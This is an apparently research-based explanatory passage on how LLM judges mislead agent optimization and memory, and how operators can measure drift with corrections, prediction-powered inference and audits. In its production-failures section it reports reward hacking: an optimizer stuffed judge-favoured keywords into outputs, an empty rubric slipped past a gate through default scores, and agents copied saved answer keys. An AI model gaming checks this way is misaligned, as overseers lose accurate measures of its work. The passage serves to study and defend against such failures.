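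Four judges from other companies showed a similar pattern. They solved 8% to 21% of the mathematics questions, with AUCs between 0.31 and 0.57, and 33% to 80% of the factual ones, with AUCs between 0.67 and 0.80. On GPQA, two small models solved 37% and 42%, well above the 25% expected from guessing, but their AUCs were 0.48 and 0.47, so solving more questions than a guesser would was not enough to tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUCs compare answers across questions, so the high AUCs on factual questions are probably inflated.

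### When the judge made the decisions

The probe measures a judge while true outcomes decide which changes are kept. When the judge decides instead, different changes are kept and later rewrites build on them, so its scores may become less reliable. Chen and colleagues ran a small experiment in which the gate, which accepted or rejected each change, used the true outcome, a judge or a random choice. A judge passed their screen if its AUC within questions was reliably above 0.5. In the table, a false accept is a change that the gate accepted although it lowered true performance, and a false reject is an improvement that the gate rejected.

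| Task and gate | AUC within questions | Final success rate | False-accept rate | False-reject rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, true outcomes | – | 90.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Factual, judge that passed the screen | 0.735 | 82.5% | 0 | 0.44 |
| Factual, judge that failed it | 0.620 | 84.2% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Factual, random | – | 87.5% | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Mathematics, true outcomes | – | 36.3% | 0 | 0 |
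| Mathematics, judge that failed the screen | 0.425 | 23.8% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mathematics, random | – | 35.0% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The judge that passed the screen never approved a harmful change, and the researchers take this as a sign that the screen predicts which kind of mistake a judge will make. But the agent did worst on factual questions with this judge, because the judge also rejected many improvements. Each gate had only three runs on the factual questions, and the results for this judge and the random gate overlapped. The rates may also come from very few decisions, since 0.33 could be one in three, so a false-accept rate of zero is weak evidence of safety.

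On mathematics, the judge did worse than random choice in both of its runs. With two runs for each gate, that would happen by chance one time in six. The result is a reasonable warning against using a judge whose scores run opposite to the truth, but the experiment needs repeating.

### From wrong scores to wrong approvals

A gate averages scores over many questions, so it can tolerate some wrong ones. Suppose a change raises an agent's true success rate from p to p′, and the judge's leniency rises from L to L′ because the new version writes differently. If sensitivity stays the same, the judged improvement is

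(S − L)(p′ − p) + (L′ − L)(1 − p′).

The first term is the real improvement, shrunk by the judge's errors. With a judge that has S = 0.735 and L = 0.265 (an AUC of 0.735), a change that raises success from 60% to 65% appears to raise it by only about 2.4 points. With 100 questions and independent runs, a gate using true outcomes would select the worse version about 23% of the time, and one using this judge about 37%. With 1,000 questions, the figures fall to 1% and 15%, so more data can make up for a weak judge.

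The second term is more dangerous. Suppose a revision to the billing skill adds instructions to sound certain and mention company policy. It doesn't make any more replies correct, but it raises the judge's leniency from 0.265 to 0.365. With 60% of replies correct, the judged success rate rises by 4 points, more than it did for the real improvement. Testing on more questions would only make the gate more likely to approve this change.

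In *Hypothesis-Driven Skill Optimization for LLM Agents*, Shang and Yang (2026) tested a gate whose errors affected only the first term. Their system runs an agent with and without each proposed skill on the same household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. The skill must improve results in three rounds, with 4, 8 and 32 tasks. Each round also includes tasks outside the skill's intended use, to check for side effects, and a model reviews how the agent's behaviour changed.

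In one experiment, the researchers randomly flipped 20% of the success labels throughout this process. They then tested the agent, which ran on the small model Qwen3-8B, and scored it on true outcomes. It succeeded in 47.6% of tasks with skills chosen using the noisy labels, 47.4% with skills chosen using correct labels, and 40.5% with no skills.

Repeated testing helps explain why the noise did so little harm. If a skill changes no outcomes, flipped labels give it roughly a one-in-three chance of seeming to help in each round, but only about a 4% chance of doing so in all three. The checks for side effects are also strict enough that, with this much noise, a harmless skill has about a 25% chance of passing them all, so the process rejects most useless skills and many good ones. In the noisy run, the process kept a narrow skill for cleaning tasks.

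But that skill can't account for the whole gain, because 7.1 points over 420 test episodes is about 30 extra successes, and the agent opened a skill in only 28 episodes. The short summaries it saw before opening a skill may have helped in other episodes, or part of the gain may be chance, since the difference has a standard error of about 3.4 points. Shang and Yang claim the result only for this model and noise level. The experiment also has no judge whose leniency depends on how the skill makes the agent write, so it doesn't test the second term.

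### What went wrong in production

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running systems that rewrite prompts for contract analysis, legal compliance and code review. It lists eleven kinds of failure in four classes: biased judges, faults in the scoring software, wrong reference labels, and reward hacking.

One failure closely matches the second term. A judge compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers. The optimizer, the model that rewrites the prompt, identified keywords the judge favoured and added an instruction to begin every explanation with a standard passage full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects. No compliance suite had more than 19 cases, so the two rates can't be based on the same number of cases, and a change in which cases the judge graded may explain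 some of the rise. The optimizer still exploited the judge's preference for keywords, even though the judge had a reference explanation to read.

In another case, the optimizer was improving the instructions of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. It replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder, and the judge returned prose without ratings. The scoring software silently filled in a 3 each time. These 3s were closer to the reference ratings than the original judge's 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the gate approved the empty rubric. A person caught the mistake later. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a safer default for judges that pass or fail an episode, where any unreadable verdict counts as a fail.

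A wrong reference label caused a third failure without any mistake by the judge. Software that converted reviewers' comments into labels marked a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge followed the label and marked the report wrong. The optimizer then removed the tax rules from the agent's prompt.

Agents also found saved answer keys in their working folders and copied them. On a suite of 47 contract cases, the agent scored 100% by copying and 68.1% once it had no access to files. Wahi discovered the copying because one case's reference answer wrongly treated an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no honest analysis would do. The system now includes such impossible cases on purpose, so a perfect score triggers an investigation.

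### Letting the judge advise

Wahi concludes that a judge should advise, but the final decision should follow fixed rules. In the resulting system, one model diagnoses failures, another drafts a change and a third reviews it, but none can apply it. Software rejects any draft that makes too many edits, tells the agent to read files or breaks the required output format, even if the reviewer approves it. After applying a change, the system reruns the training cases and restores the old prompt if the pass rate falls.

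The report counts 13 rejections or reversals over about 50 rounds. Six were changes that the reviewing model had approved but that lowered the measured pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3% on a small suite. This is useful evidence that reading a proposed change can't replace running it. The total needs some caution because it includes the empty rubric, which, according to the report, the gate approved and a person caught.

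The fixed rules also leave the judge with more influence than the recommendation suggests. In the two suites of commercial contracts, an LLM judge decides whether each output satisfies a written requirement, and the resulting pass rate determines whether a change stays. A change that exploits the judge's preferences in wording would raise this pass rate and survive the rerun. Limiting the judge to advice therefore works fully only when success can be measured without it.

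Wahi acknowledges the limits of this record. It comes from one practitioner using one family of models, with single runs, mostly small suites and systems that outsiders can't inspect. The failures came up during other work, so counting them doesn't show how common each kind is. The report also doesn't compare the system with and without the safeguards. Its best evidence that improvements carry over to new cases is a gain of only two cases out of 19 held out (10.5 points).

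### Judging finished skills and single edits

A judge can also read a skill itself instead of the answers the skill produces. The judge then doesn't have to solve the tasks, so Chen and colleagues' formula doesn't apply. Instead, the judge can look for signs of a bad skill, such as a rule that fits one spreadsheet but is written as if it applied to all of them.

Piao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge of skills from seven methods over six benchmarks. It rated each finished skill on how general, applicable, practical, robust and clear it was. In 108 of the 126 pairs of skills on the same benchmark (86%), the skill with the higher rating also did better on new tasks. Ten of the other 18 pairs had equal test scores, so the judge was clearly wrong in only eight.

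The 126 pairs overlap heavily because they come from only 42 ratings, and two of the benchmarks share the same skills. The researchers' own method, which appears in 36 of the pairs, also had the best test score on every benchmark. Even if the judge ranked all 36 correctly, it also ranked 72 of the other 90 correctly (80%), which is still a good result. However, the judge's questions reflect the same idea of a good skill as the researchers' method, so skills that fail for other reasons might be harder for it to rank.

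A gate usually has to judge a single edit, and the judge did much worse at this. Piao and colleagues asked it to predict the effects of 45 proposed edits. The rank correlation between its predictions and the actual change in performance on new tasks was 0.39 for 21 spreadsheet edits and about zero for 24 edits to biomedical programming skills. With only 21 edits, a correlation of 0.39 could be due to chance.

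In one run, the judge predicted that two edits would do harm, and it was right about only one. The first edit told the agent to check its files and the shape of its data, and raised the success rate on new tasks by 10 points. The second changed an instruction to create a summary file when required into an instruction to always create one, and success fell by 5 points.

Some of the weak correlation is probably measurement noise. The test sets had between 17 and 40 tasks, so one task moves the score by 2.5 to 5.9 points, about as much as many single edits would. Even a perfect judge would not have matched such noisy results closely. Piao and colleagues recommend using a judge to rank finished skills, which takes little compute, and running the tasks before accepting an edit. That advice still holds, because a gate that relies on the judge's reading would approve edits on very weak evidence.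 Running the tasks can take far more tokens than proposing and reviewing changes. In one of Wahi's runs, the models used about 15,000 tokens to propose and review changes and about 45 million to test them.

### Fitting a judge to a few known answers

One way to correct a lenient judge is to revise its instructions until it agrees with people. Wahi tried this over six rounds with the code-rating judge. After four rounds of changes to the rubric and instructions, exact agreement with the reference ratings had fallen from 46.3% (25 of 54 code directories) to 42.6%. Requiring the judge to write its reasons before its score then raised agreement to 51.9% (28 directories), only three more directories than the original judge. For 39 of the 54 directories, the reference ratings came from a model tuned on human ratings of the other 15.

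The small set of human ratings also made it easy to overestimate the judge's reliability. The judge agreed with the ratings on 80% of the 15 directories used to tune its instructions, but on only 51.9% of all 54. If the 54 include those 15, agreement on the rest was about 41%, or about half what an operator would have expected from the tuning set alone.

The risk grows when a system revises its own judge as it runs. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), a review of research on self-improving systems, found 14 studies in which the system changes its own evaluator, rubric or tests. Eight of them reported no fixed outside reference to control those changes.

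In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang and colleagues revise the metric but tie it to fixed references. Their system, described earlier, searches for a set of fault detectors that fits ten reference items, then checks the result on items not used in the search. The search also favours combinations of detectors that match the consensus on a larger set of unlabelled outputs.

Ten items alone are too few to identify a good metric. If each item is either good or bad, a metric that guesses at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten. A search through 1,000 such metrics would find a perfect match about 62% of the time. The consensus requirement narrows the choice, but it also has a weakness, since detectors that never report a fault always agree with one another.

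This may explain why the metric became a detector that no longer distinguished good work from bad when Zhang and colleagues removed the safeguards that tie it to its references. Removing the rules for adding and retiring detectors did not have this effect, so the references seem to matter more than the details of the search.

The unread items matter for the same reason. They can reveal when a metric fits the ten references by luck, provided that there are enough unread items and they include the mistakes the agent makes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly recommends keeping a set of expert-labelled cases out of any judge's development and measuring the judge's errors on good and bad work separately. If a developer revises the metric every time it fails the audit, the search begins to fit the audit items too, and the next audit needs new ones.

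## Measuring drift in a running agent when few outcomes can be checked

An agent drifts when the gap between its stored rewards and its true success rate grows. To measure that gap, an operator needs true outcomes, and people usually have time to establish only a few. As an invented example, suppose the billing agent handles 10,000 episodes a month, an LLM judge scores all of them, and people check 200. The judge passes 70% of episodes in January and 80% in June, so the agent seems to have improved.

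### Why the pass rate hides the decline

Let θ be the true success rate. With sensitivity S and leniency L, the judge has a pass rate of

P = Sθ + L(1 − θ).

Suppose sensitivity stayed at 0.90 while leniency rose from 0.30 to 0.65. The following episodes would produce the two pass rates.

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Successful episodes | 6,667 | 6,000 |
| Successful episodes that the judge passes | 6,000 | 5,400 |
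| Failed episodes | 3,333 | 4,000 |
| Failed episodes that the judge passes | 1,000 | 2,600 |
| Judge's pass rate | 70% | 80% |
| True success rate | 66.7% | 60% |
| Wrong among new trusted memories | 14.3% | 32.5% |

The true success rate fell by almost 7 points, and the share of new success marks that were wrong more than doubled. The pass rate still rose, because the judge passed 1,600 more failures and only 600 fewer successes.

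Scoring more episodes wouldn't show how often the agent really succeeds. With 10,000 episodes, chance already moves the pass rate by less than a point. But an 80% pass rate would fit a true success rate of 83% if leniency had stayed at 0.30, or 33% if leniency had reached 0.75.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the operator knows S and L, solving the equation for θ gives the true success rate:

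θ = (P − L) / (S − L).

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for imperfect medical screening tests. It gives (0.70 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), or 66.7%, for January and (0.80 − 0.65)/(0.90 − 0.65), or 60%, for June.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) simulated a judge with the January judge's error rates, using 1,000 judged answers and 200 checked ones. The raw pass rate was too high when the true success rate was below 75% and too low when it was above. The 95% intervals around the corrected estimate contained the true value about 95% of the time, while those around the raw pass rate almost never did.

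The correction needs a judge that passes successes more often than failures, a condition that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states explicitly. The formula also divides by the difference between S and L, so a small difference magnifies any error in the pass rate. In June the difference was 0.25, which multiplies any such error by four.

The correction amplifies errors less when the judge is more accurate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide which of 65,704 pairs of items from scientific reviews were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model's sensitivity was 0.87 and its leniency was 0.03, so the formula multiplies errors by only about 1.2. The paper lists as a limitation that the correction assumes the same error rates for every pair.

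### How uncertain leniency is after 200 checks

A random sample of 200 January episodes contains about 67 failures, and only those can be used to estimate leniency. If the judge passed 20 of them, L is 0.30, with a 95% interval from about 0.20 to 0.42. Putting those two limits into the formula gives true success rates of 71% and 58%.

When the uncertainty in S is included, the corrected January estimate has a margin of about 8.5 points either way. If the operator ignores the judge and counts the successes among the 200 checked episodes, the margin is 6.5 points. By June the corrected estimate's margin has grown to 21 points, compared with 6.8 for the checks alone. So in both months the corrected estimate is less precise than one based only on the checks.

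Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge beats the same number of human checks. If half the answers are right, and the judge is equally accurate on right and wrong ones, it must be correct at least 85% of the time. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' replies, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

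The correction's advantage is that the checked episodes don't have to be a random sample of the month. Lee and colleagues show that it stays accurate when the checked set has a different success rate from the month's episodes, provided that S and L are the same in both. An operator could therefore measure leniency on a set with many failures, such as the faults planted in a defect-injection audit, as long as the judge passes those failures as often as it passes the agent's real ones.

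### Why old error rates cannot correct new scores

If the operator reuses January's measurements of S and L in June, the formula gives (0.80 − 0.30)/0.60, or 83%. The operator would report a rise of almost 17 points when true success had fallen by 7, and the corrected figure would be further from the truth than the raw pass rate.

Leniency can rise this much without any change to the judge. The billing judge from the first section passed 80% of wrong replies about plan changes and 10% of wrong replies about invoices. Its overall leniency is 0.30 if plan changes account for 29% of the failures, and 0.65 if they account for 79%. Memory could cause such a shift, because the agent copies the plan-change mistakes that the judge passed but is less likely to copy the invoice mistakes, most of which were marked as failures. The judge then misses a growing share of the remaining failures, so an old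 value of L will tend to be too low.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using the same judge error rates for two models can badly distort a comparison between them. Two small models answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions, and Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with an S − L of 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The Rogan-Gladen correction with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from 49 to 19 points behind. When the rates were measured separately for each model, the interval included Gemma's actual lead, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

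For this purpose, an agent in January and the same agent in June are like two models, because different precedents lead to different mistakes. A shared correction can mislead even when there is no significant change in S − L. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the difference in S − L between them could have been chance, but the shared correction still put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie.

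An operator can check whether the judge has changed, for example after an update by its provider, by having it score the same saved episodes every month. If those verdicts stay the same but L rises in the monthly audit, the agent's failures have changed. The operator can also run a replacement judge as a non-intervening probe to measure its error rates before the agent stores its scores.

### Prediction-powered inference

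Another method starts from the human checks and uses the judge only to adjust for luck in which episodes people happened to check. Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, estimates the true success rate as

θ = Y + λ(P − P_c).

Here Y is the share of checked episodes that really succeeded, P_c is the judge's pass rate on the same episodes, and P is its pass rate on the unchecked ones. The weight λ determines how much the judge's scores affect the estimate. The original version sets λ to 1, and a later version, PPI++, sets it to make the estimate as precise as possible.

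Suppose people check 200 episodes from June, of which the judge passed 150 and rejected 50. The judge passed 80% of all June episodes, so a representative sample would have 160 passes and 40 rejections, and this one looks slightly worse than the month. People find that 101 of the passed episodes and 15 of the rejected ones succeeded, which makes Y 58%. With λ = 1, the estimate is 58 + (80 − 75), or 63%. This adjusts too much, because a pass from this judge is only weak evidence of success. About 67% of passed episodes succeeded, compared with 30% of rejected ones. The best weight is roughly the difference between those shares, 0.37, which gives an estimate of 59.8%.

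*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that PPI remains unbiased even if the judge is biased, and that with a suitable weight it is at least as precise as the checks alone. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that, in large samples, even the original version of PPI is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction. They also prove that the version with the best weight reaches the theoretical limit of precision for a judge that only passes or fails. The table uses their formulas and the Rogan-Gladen formula to calculate the 95% margin of error, in percentage points, for the billing agent.

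| Estimate from 200 random checks | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Checks alone | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 8.5 | 21 |
| PPI with λ = 1 | 5.7 | 7.4 |
| PPI with the best λ | 5.2 | 6.5 |

The improvement over the checks alone is modest, and it shrinks as the judge gets worse. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that the judge's scores reduce the number of checks needed by a fraction about equal to the square of the correlation between score and truth. That square is 0.38 in January and 0.09 in June, so 200 checks combined with the judge's scores are as informative as about 320 checks alone in January and about 220 in June.

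The judge's scores can't replace the checks. *No Free Lunch* (2025) points out that PPI++ still relies heavily on the small checked sample even with unlimited judge scores. Estimating λ, the weight given to those scores, from the same sample also adds noise. Using a weight from an earlier audit avoids this, and if that weight is outdated, the estimate is less precise but still unbiased.

PPI requires people to check episodes chosen at random from the month they want to measure. If they check mostly disputed bills, PPI will apply the failure rate among disputes to the whole month. A very weak judge can also distort the estimate. In the biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points instead of 5, and the interval excluded the true difference.

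### Telling a real change from chance

Even the best of these estimates would probably miss the fall from 66.7% to 60%. With 200 audited episodes a month, the difference between two monthly estimates has a margin of error of about 8.3 points, so the audit would find a significant fall only about 35% of the time. The two-group formula in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* gives about 640 checks a month to detect the fall 80% of the time, or about 820 without the judge's scores. Pooling three or four months of checks would also work, but the bad precedents would stay in use for longer.

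The drift is much easier to detect. The gap between the pass rate and true success grew from 3.3 to 20 points, and the same 200 checks a month would reveal a change that large more than 90% of the time. They would also show the judge becoming more lenient, from passing about 20 of 67 failures to about 52 of 80. An operator may therefore know that the judge has become unreliable while still being unsure whether the agent has got worse. The judge's unreliability is reason enough to stop saving success marks based on its scores alone.

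Testing every month makes a false alarm more likely. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, an agent that isn't drifting has about a 46% chance of setting off at least one in a year. Comparing each month only with the one before can miss slow drift, which may never produce a significant monthly change.

A running total detects slow drift better. Each month the operator takes the estimated gap, subtracts the normal gap and a small allowance for noise, and adds the result to the total, which can't fall below zero. Suppose the normal gap is 3 points, the allowance is 2, and the alarm sounds when the total reaches 12. If the gap over five months is 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 points, the total is 0, 1, 5, 12 and 22, so the alarm sounds in the fourth month. The operator should estimate the normal gap from several early audits, since an error in that figure enters the total every month.

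### Which episodes people should check

A uniform random sample is the most versatile. It includes both episodes the judge passed and episodes it rejected, so the operator can estimate θ, L, S and the share of trusted memories that are wrong. But it treats all memories alike, regardless of how often the agent uses them.

Sampling only trusted memories gains little precision when the judge passes most episodes. In June, a uniform sample of 200 episodes would contain about 160 passed ones. Checking 200 passed episodes instead would narrow the margin of error on the share that were wrongly passed from 7.3 to 6.5 points, but the operator would learn nothing about the 2,000 rejected episodes and couldn't estimate S or L. If 67.5% of the passed episodes succeeded, the overall success rate could be anywhere from 54% to 74%, depending on how many of the rejected ones also succeeded.

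For the harm that memory does, the most relevant measure is the reuse-weighted error rate:

E = Σ nᵢ(1 − Uᵢ) / Σ nᵢ, summed over the trusted memories.

Here nᵢ is the number of times the agent retrieved memory i during the month, and Uᵢ is the true outcome of the episode stored in that memory. E is the share of retrievals that gave the agent a wrong memory marked as a success. Asadolahi and colleagues define a similar quantity, the total influence of wrong memories, which also weights each memory by how much the agent trusts it. An operator can count retrievals in a log but would need an experiment to measure trust.

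Suppose half of all retrievals go to 100 of June's 8,000 new trusted memories, and 60 of those 100 are wrong. The share of wrong memories is still 32.5%, but the reuse-weighted error rate is about 46%. A uniform sample of 200 episodes would include only about two of those 100 memories, so it would almost certainly not reveal the difference.

To estimate E, the operator draws retrievals at random from the log and has people check the memory behind each one. The estimate is the share of draws that lead to a wrong memory. The same memory can be drawn several times but needs checking only once, so 200 draws would take about 163 checks in this example. The sample can't include memories the agent has never retrieved, so this method can't detect a new mistake until the agent first retrieves it.

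The billing company could split its checks evenly between the two plans. With 100 uniform checks and 100 draws from the log, it could estimate June's true success rate to within about 9 points and E to within about 10. The people making these checks should not see the judge's verdict, because it might sway them.

The calculation also changes if people check episodes in batches, such as four from each of 50 customers. Episodes about the same customer tend to fail together, so these 200 contain less information than 200 drawn separately. An operator can account for this by resampling whole customers when calculating the interval, as the review study did with whole papers and *Competence, Not Accuracy* did with whole questions.

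### Finding out whether memory is the cause

True success can fall for reasons other than the agent's memory. June's customers may have asked harder questions, or the company may have changed its credit rules. To separate these causes, the operator can run different versions of the agent on the same June requests, using copies of the accounts so that the tests don't affect customers.

The simplest comparison is between the current agent and the same agent without memory. A second comparison is with the same agent using a copy of the memory saved in January. Suppose the current agent succeeds on 60% of the requests, the version with January's memory on 66%, and the version without memory on 57%. Memory still helps overall, but the entries added since January seem to have made the agent worse. If all three versions had dropped by the same amount since January, a change in the requests or the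 underlying model would be a more likely cause.

The frozen copy lacks anything useful the agent has learned since January. If the company changed its credit rules in April, the January memory will look worse on June's requests for reasons unrelated to the judge. The copy also contains any mistakes the judge had already approved by January.

People still have to establish which replies were right. The operator can't rely on the judge because precedents change how the agent writes, which may change how lenient the judge is. Checking three replies to one request takes less work than checking three separate episodes, because the person reads the account and the rules only once. Using the same requests for each version also makes the comparison more precise. If two versions differ in outcome on 15% of 500 requests, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.4 points.

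These comparisons show whether memory does harm, but not how much of that harm comes from wrong scores. The operator can measure this on a benchmark, where the true outcomes are known, by running one agent that stores the judge's scores and another that stores the true ones. Both agents get the same tasks in the same order. The difference between their final success rates shows how much the judge's errors reduce success. The BIRD experiment lacked this comparison. The result of such a test may not carry over to customers whose requests differ from the benchmark's tasks.

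Shuffling the tasks also helps, because if the hardest ones come last, success will fall during the run even if memory works well. If success still declines on average over several shuffles, the growing memory is probably the cause. Several runs are necessary anyway, because a memory agent's results can vary widely from one run to the next, as ReasoningBank's did on web tasks.

### Tasks with known answers

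An operator can also slip test requests with known answers into the agent's work every month. For the billing agent, these might come from invented customers who change plans mid-month. The agent should use its memory as usual but not store these episodes, or it will learn the test. Changing the names, dates and amounts makes the agent less likely to copy an answer.

A small set of tasks can reveal drift if the agent repeats them. Suppose an agent attempts the same 100 tasks in January and June, and gets 12 right only in January and 3 right only in June, a net fall of 9. If the agent hadn't changed, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3.5% of the time. Because the tasks are the same, differences between January's and June's customers don't affect the comparison.

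Some variation comes from the model itself, which may answer the same request differently on a second run. Wahi found that re-running an unchanged suite usually changed the result by at most one case, but acknowledges not having studied the variation properly. An operator can estimate this noise by running the suite several times on the same day.

Known answers also give the judge's error rates on these tasks without further human work. But the person who writes the tasks may overlook the same things the agent does. If no task covers whether credits are automatic, the agent can do well every month while it misleads real customers.

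### Outcomes that arrive late

Some true outcomes become known without an audit, such as when a customer complains that a credit is missing or an employee reverses a charge. This evidence is valuable because it doesn't depend on the judge, but it covers only the failures that someone notices.

Suppose 10% of customers who receive a wrong reply complain within 60 days, along with 1% of those who receive a right one. January's episodes would lead to 400 complaints and June's to 460, a difference barely large enough to distinguish from chance. If June's replies are more convincing and only 8% of misled customers complain, June's total falls to 380. The complaint rate would then fall even though the agent got worse, because the same confident wording can persuade both the judge and the customer.

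The operator should group complaints by the month of the original reply and count only those made within 60 days of the reply. Otherwise the latest month will look better than it was, because its customers have had less time to complain. Individual complaints also help the operator find errors and see where they were reused. In the June example, 87% of complaints concern replies that were wrong, and the retrieval log shows which later episodes used each of those replies as a precedent.

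In some fields, the outcome of every episode becomes known. *Closing the Feedback Loop* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learns written rules for forecasting share prices five days ahead. Once the true outcome is known, a critic model compares the agent's reasoning with a forecast made without any rules, and the system records whether each rule helped. If a rule repeatedly does harm, the system removes it from the agent's prompt but keeps the rule and its record in case conditions change back.

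In the reported test, stored experience made forecasts much better than having no memory when the system included this review, and worse than having no memory when the same experience was used without it. The test covers only five large American companies in 2017, so the evidence is narrow. The market determines whether a forecast was right, but the critic, which is also a language model, has to judge which rule deserves the credit and can be wrong about that.

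### When agreement among judges misleads

A second judge can score every episode with only extra model calls, and a sudden drop in agreement between the two judges is a useful sign that one of them has changed. High or rising agreement is much weaker evidence that their scores are still accurate.

Suppose the billing company adds a second judge with the same error rates as the first. The two pass exactly the same wrong replies about plan changes, perhaps because both treat credits as automatic, but their other mistakes are independent. In January they agree on about 84% of episodes. By June plan changes account for most of the failures, and the judges agree on about 88%. Agreement rises while the true success rate falls, because the agent now makes more of the mistakes that both judges miss.

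The panels of judges on the fact memories had the same weakness. Disagreement between judges can still help people choose episodes to inspect, if they also check a random sample of the episodes where the judges agree. The operator needs to keep the two groups separate when estimating the success rate, because disputed episodes are not typical of the month's episodes.

### Monitoring at a deployed ordering agent

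*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared automatic monitoring with human review for a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders, using generated conversations instead of real ones. In one batch of 100, the automatic gate passed every conversation, while human reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects. The Rogan-Gladen correction can't recover the true defect rate from a 100% pass rate, because a gate that never fails anything produces the same result however many defects there are.

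The cause was partly a fault in the surrounding software. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule, and it never used the judge's quality scores. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected faults in 125, and the gate passed all of them. Of these notes, 114 concerned the shopping cart or the step in which customers confirm an order. The judge's form had no category for such faults, so the judge recorded 113 of them under "brand voice".

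An operator can look for this kind of fault by planting an error in one episode and tracing it from the judge's note to the stored score. Findings from human review need checking too. In another batch, reviewers raised 147 suspected problems, and a second check that tried to refute each one confirmed 85. The study examined a quality gate, not an agent that learns from stored scores, so it doesn't show whether this kind of monitoring would catch drift.

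### Comparing the methods

The table compares these methods for an agent like the billing one, and adds the answer-free checks that LUCID used on database queries.

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate | Sudden changes in the judge or the requests | A fall in success when leniency rises | Almost nothing |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | A change in true success, if L and S are current | Changes in L or S since the last measurement | Known successes and failures, renewed as the agent changes |
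| PPI on a uniform sample | A growing gap between scores and truth | Small falls in success; errors concentrated in a few popular memories | About 200 random checks a month |
| Checks on trusted memories only | Wrong precedents | Good episodes that the judge rejected | Same cost per check as a uniform sample |
| Checks weighted by reuse | The mistakes that the agent copies most | Mistakes it has not yet reused | Retrieval logs and human checks |
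| Running total of the monthly gap | Slow drift | Harm between audits | No extra checks |
| Same agent without memory | Whether memory helps overall | Which entries do harm | A second run and checks on its replies |
| Memory frozen at an earlier date | Harm from recent entries | Mistakes already in the frozen copy | A saved copy, a second run and checks |
| True-label memory on a benchmark | The total cost of the judge's errors | Problems specific to the real deployment | Two full benchmark runs |
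| Shuffled task order | Effects of order and luck | Mistakes that arise in every order | Several full runs |
| Tasks with known answers | Declines on familiar kinds of task | Kinds of failure that nobody anticipated | Writing and renewing the tasks |
| Complaints and reversals | Failures that people notice | Failures that nobody reports | Little money, but weeks of delay |
| Agreement among judges | A change in one judge | Errors that the judges share | One more model call per episode |
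| Answer-free checks | Crashes, empty results and copied values | Wrong results that look normal | Software written for each kind of task |
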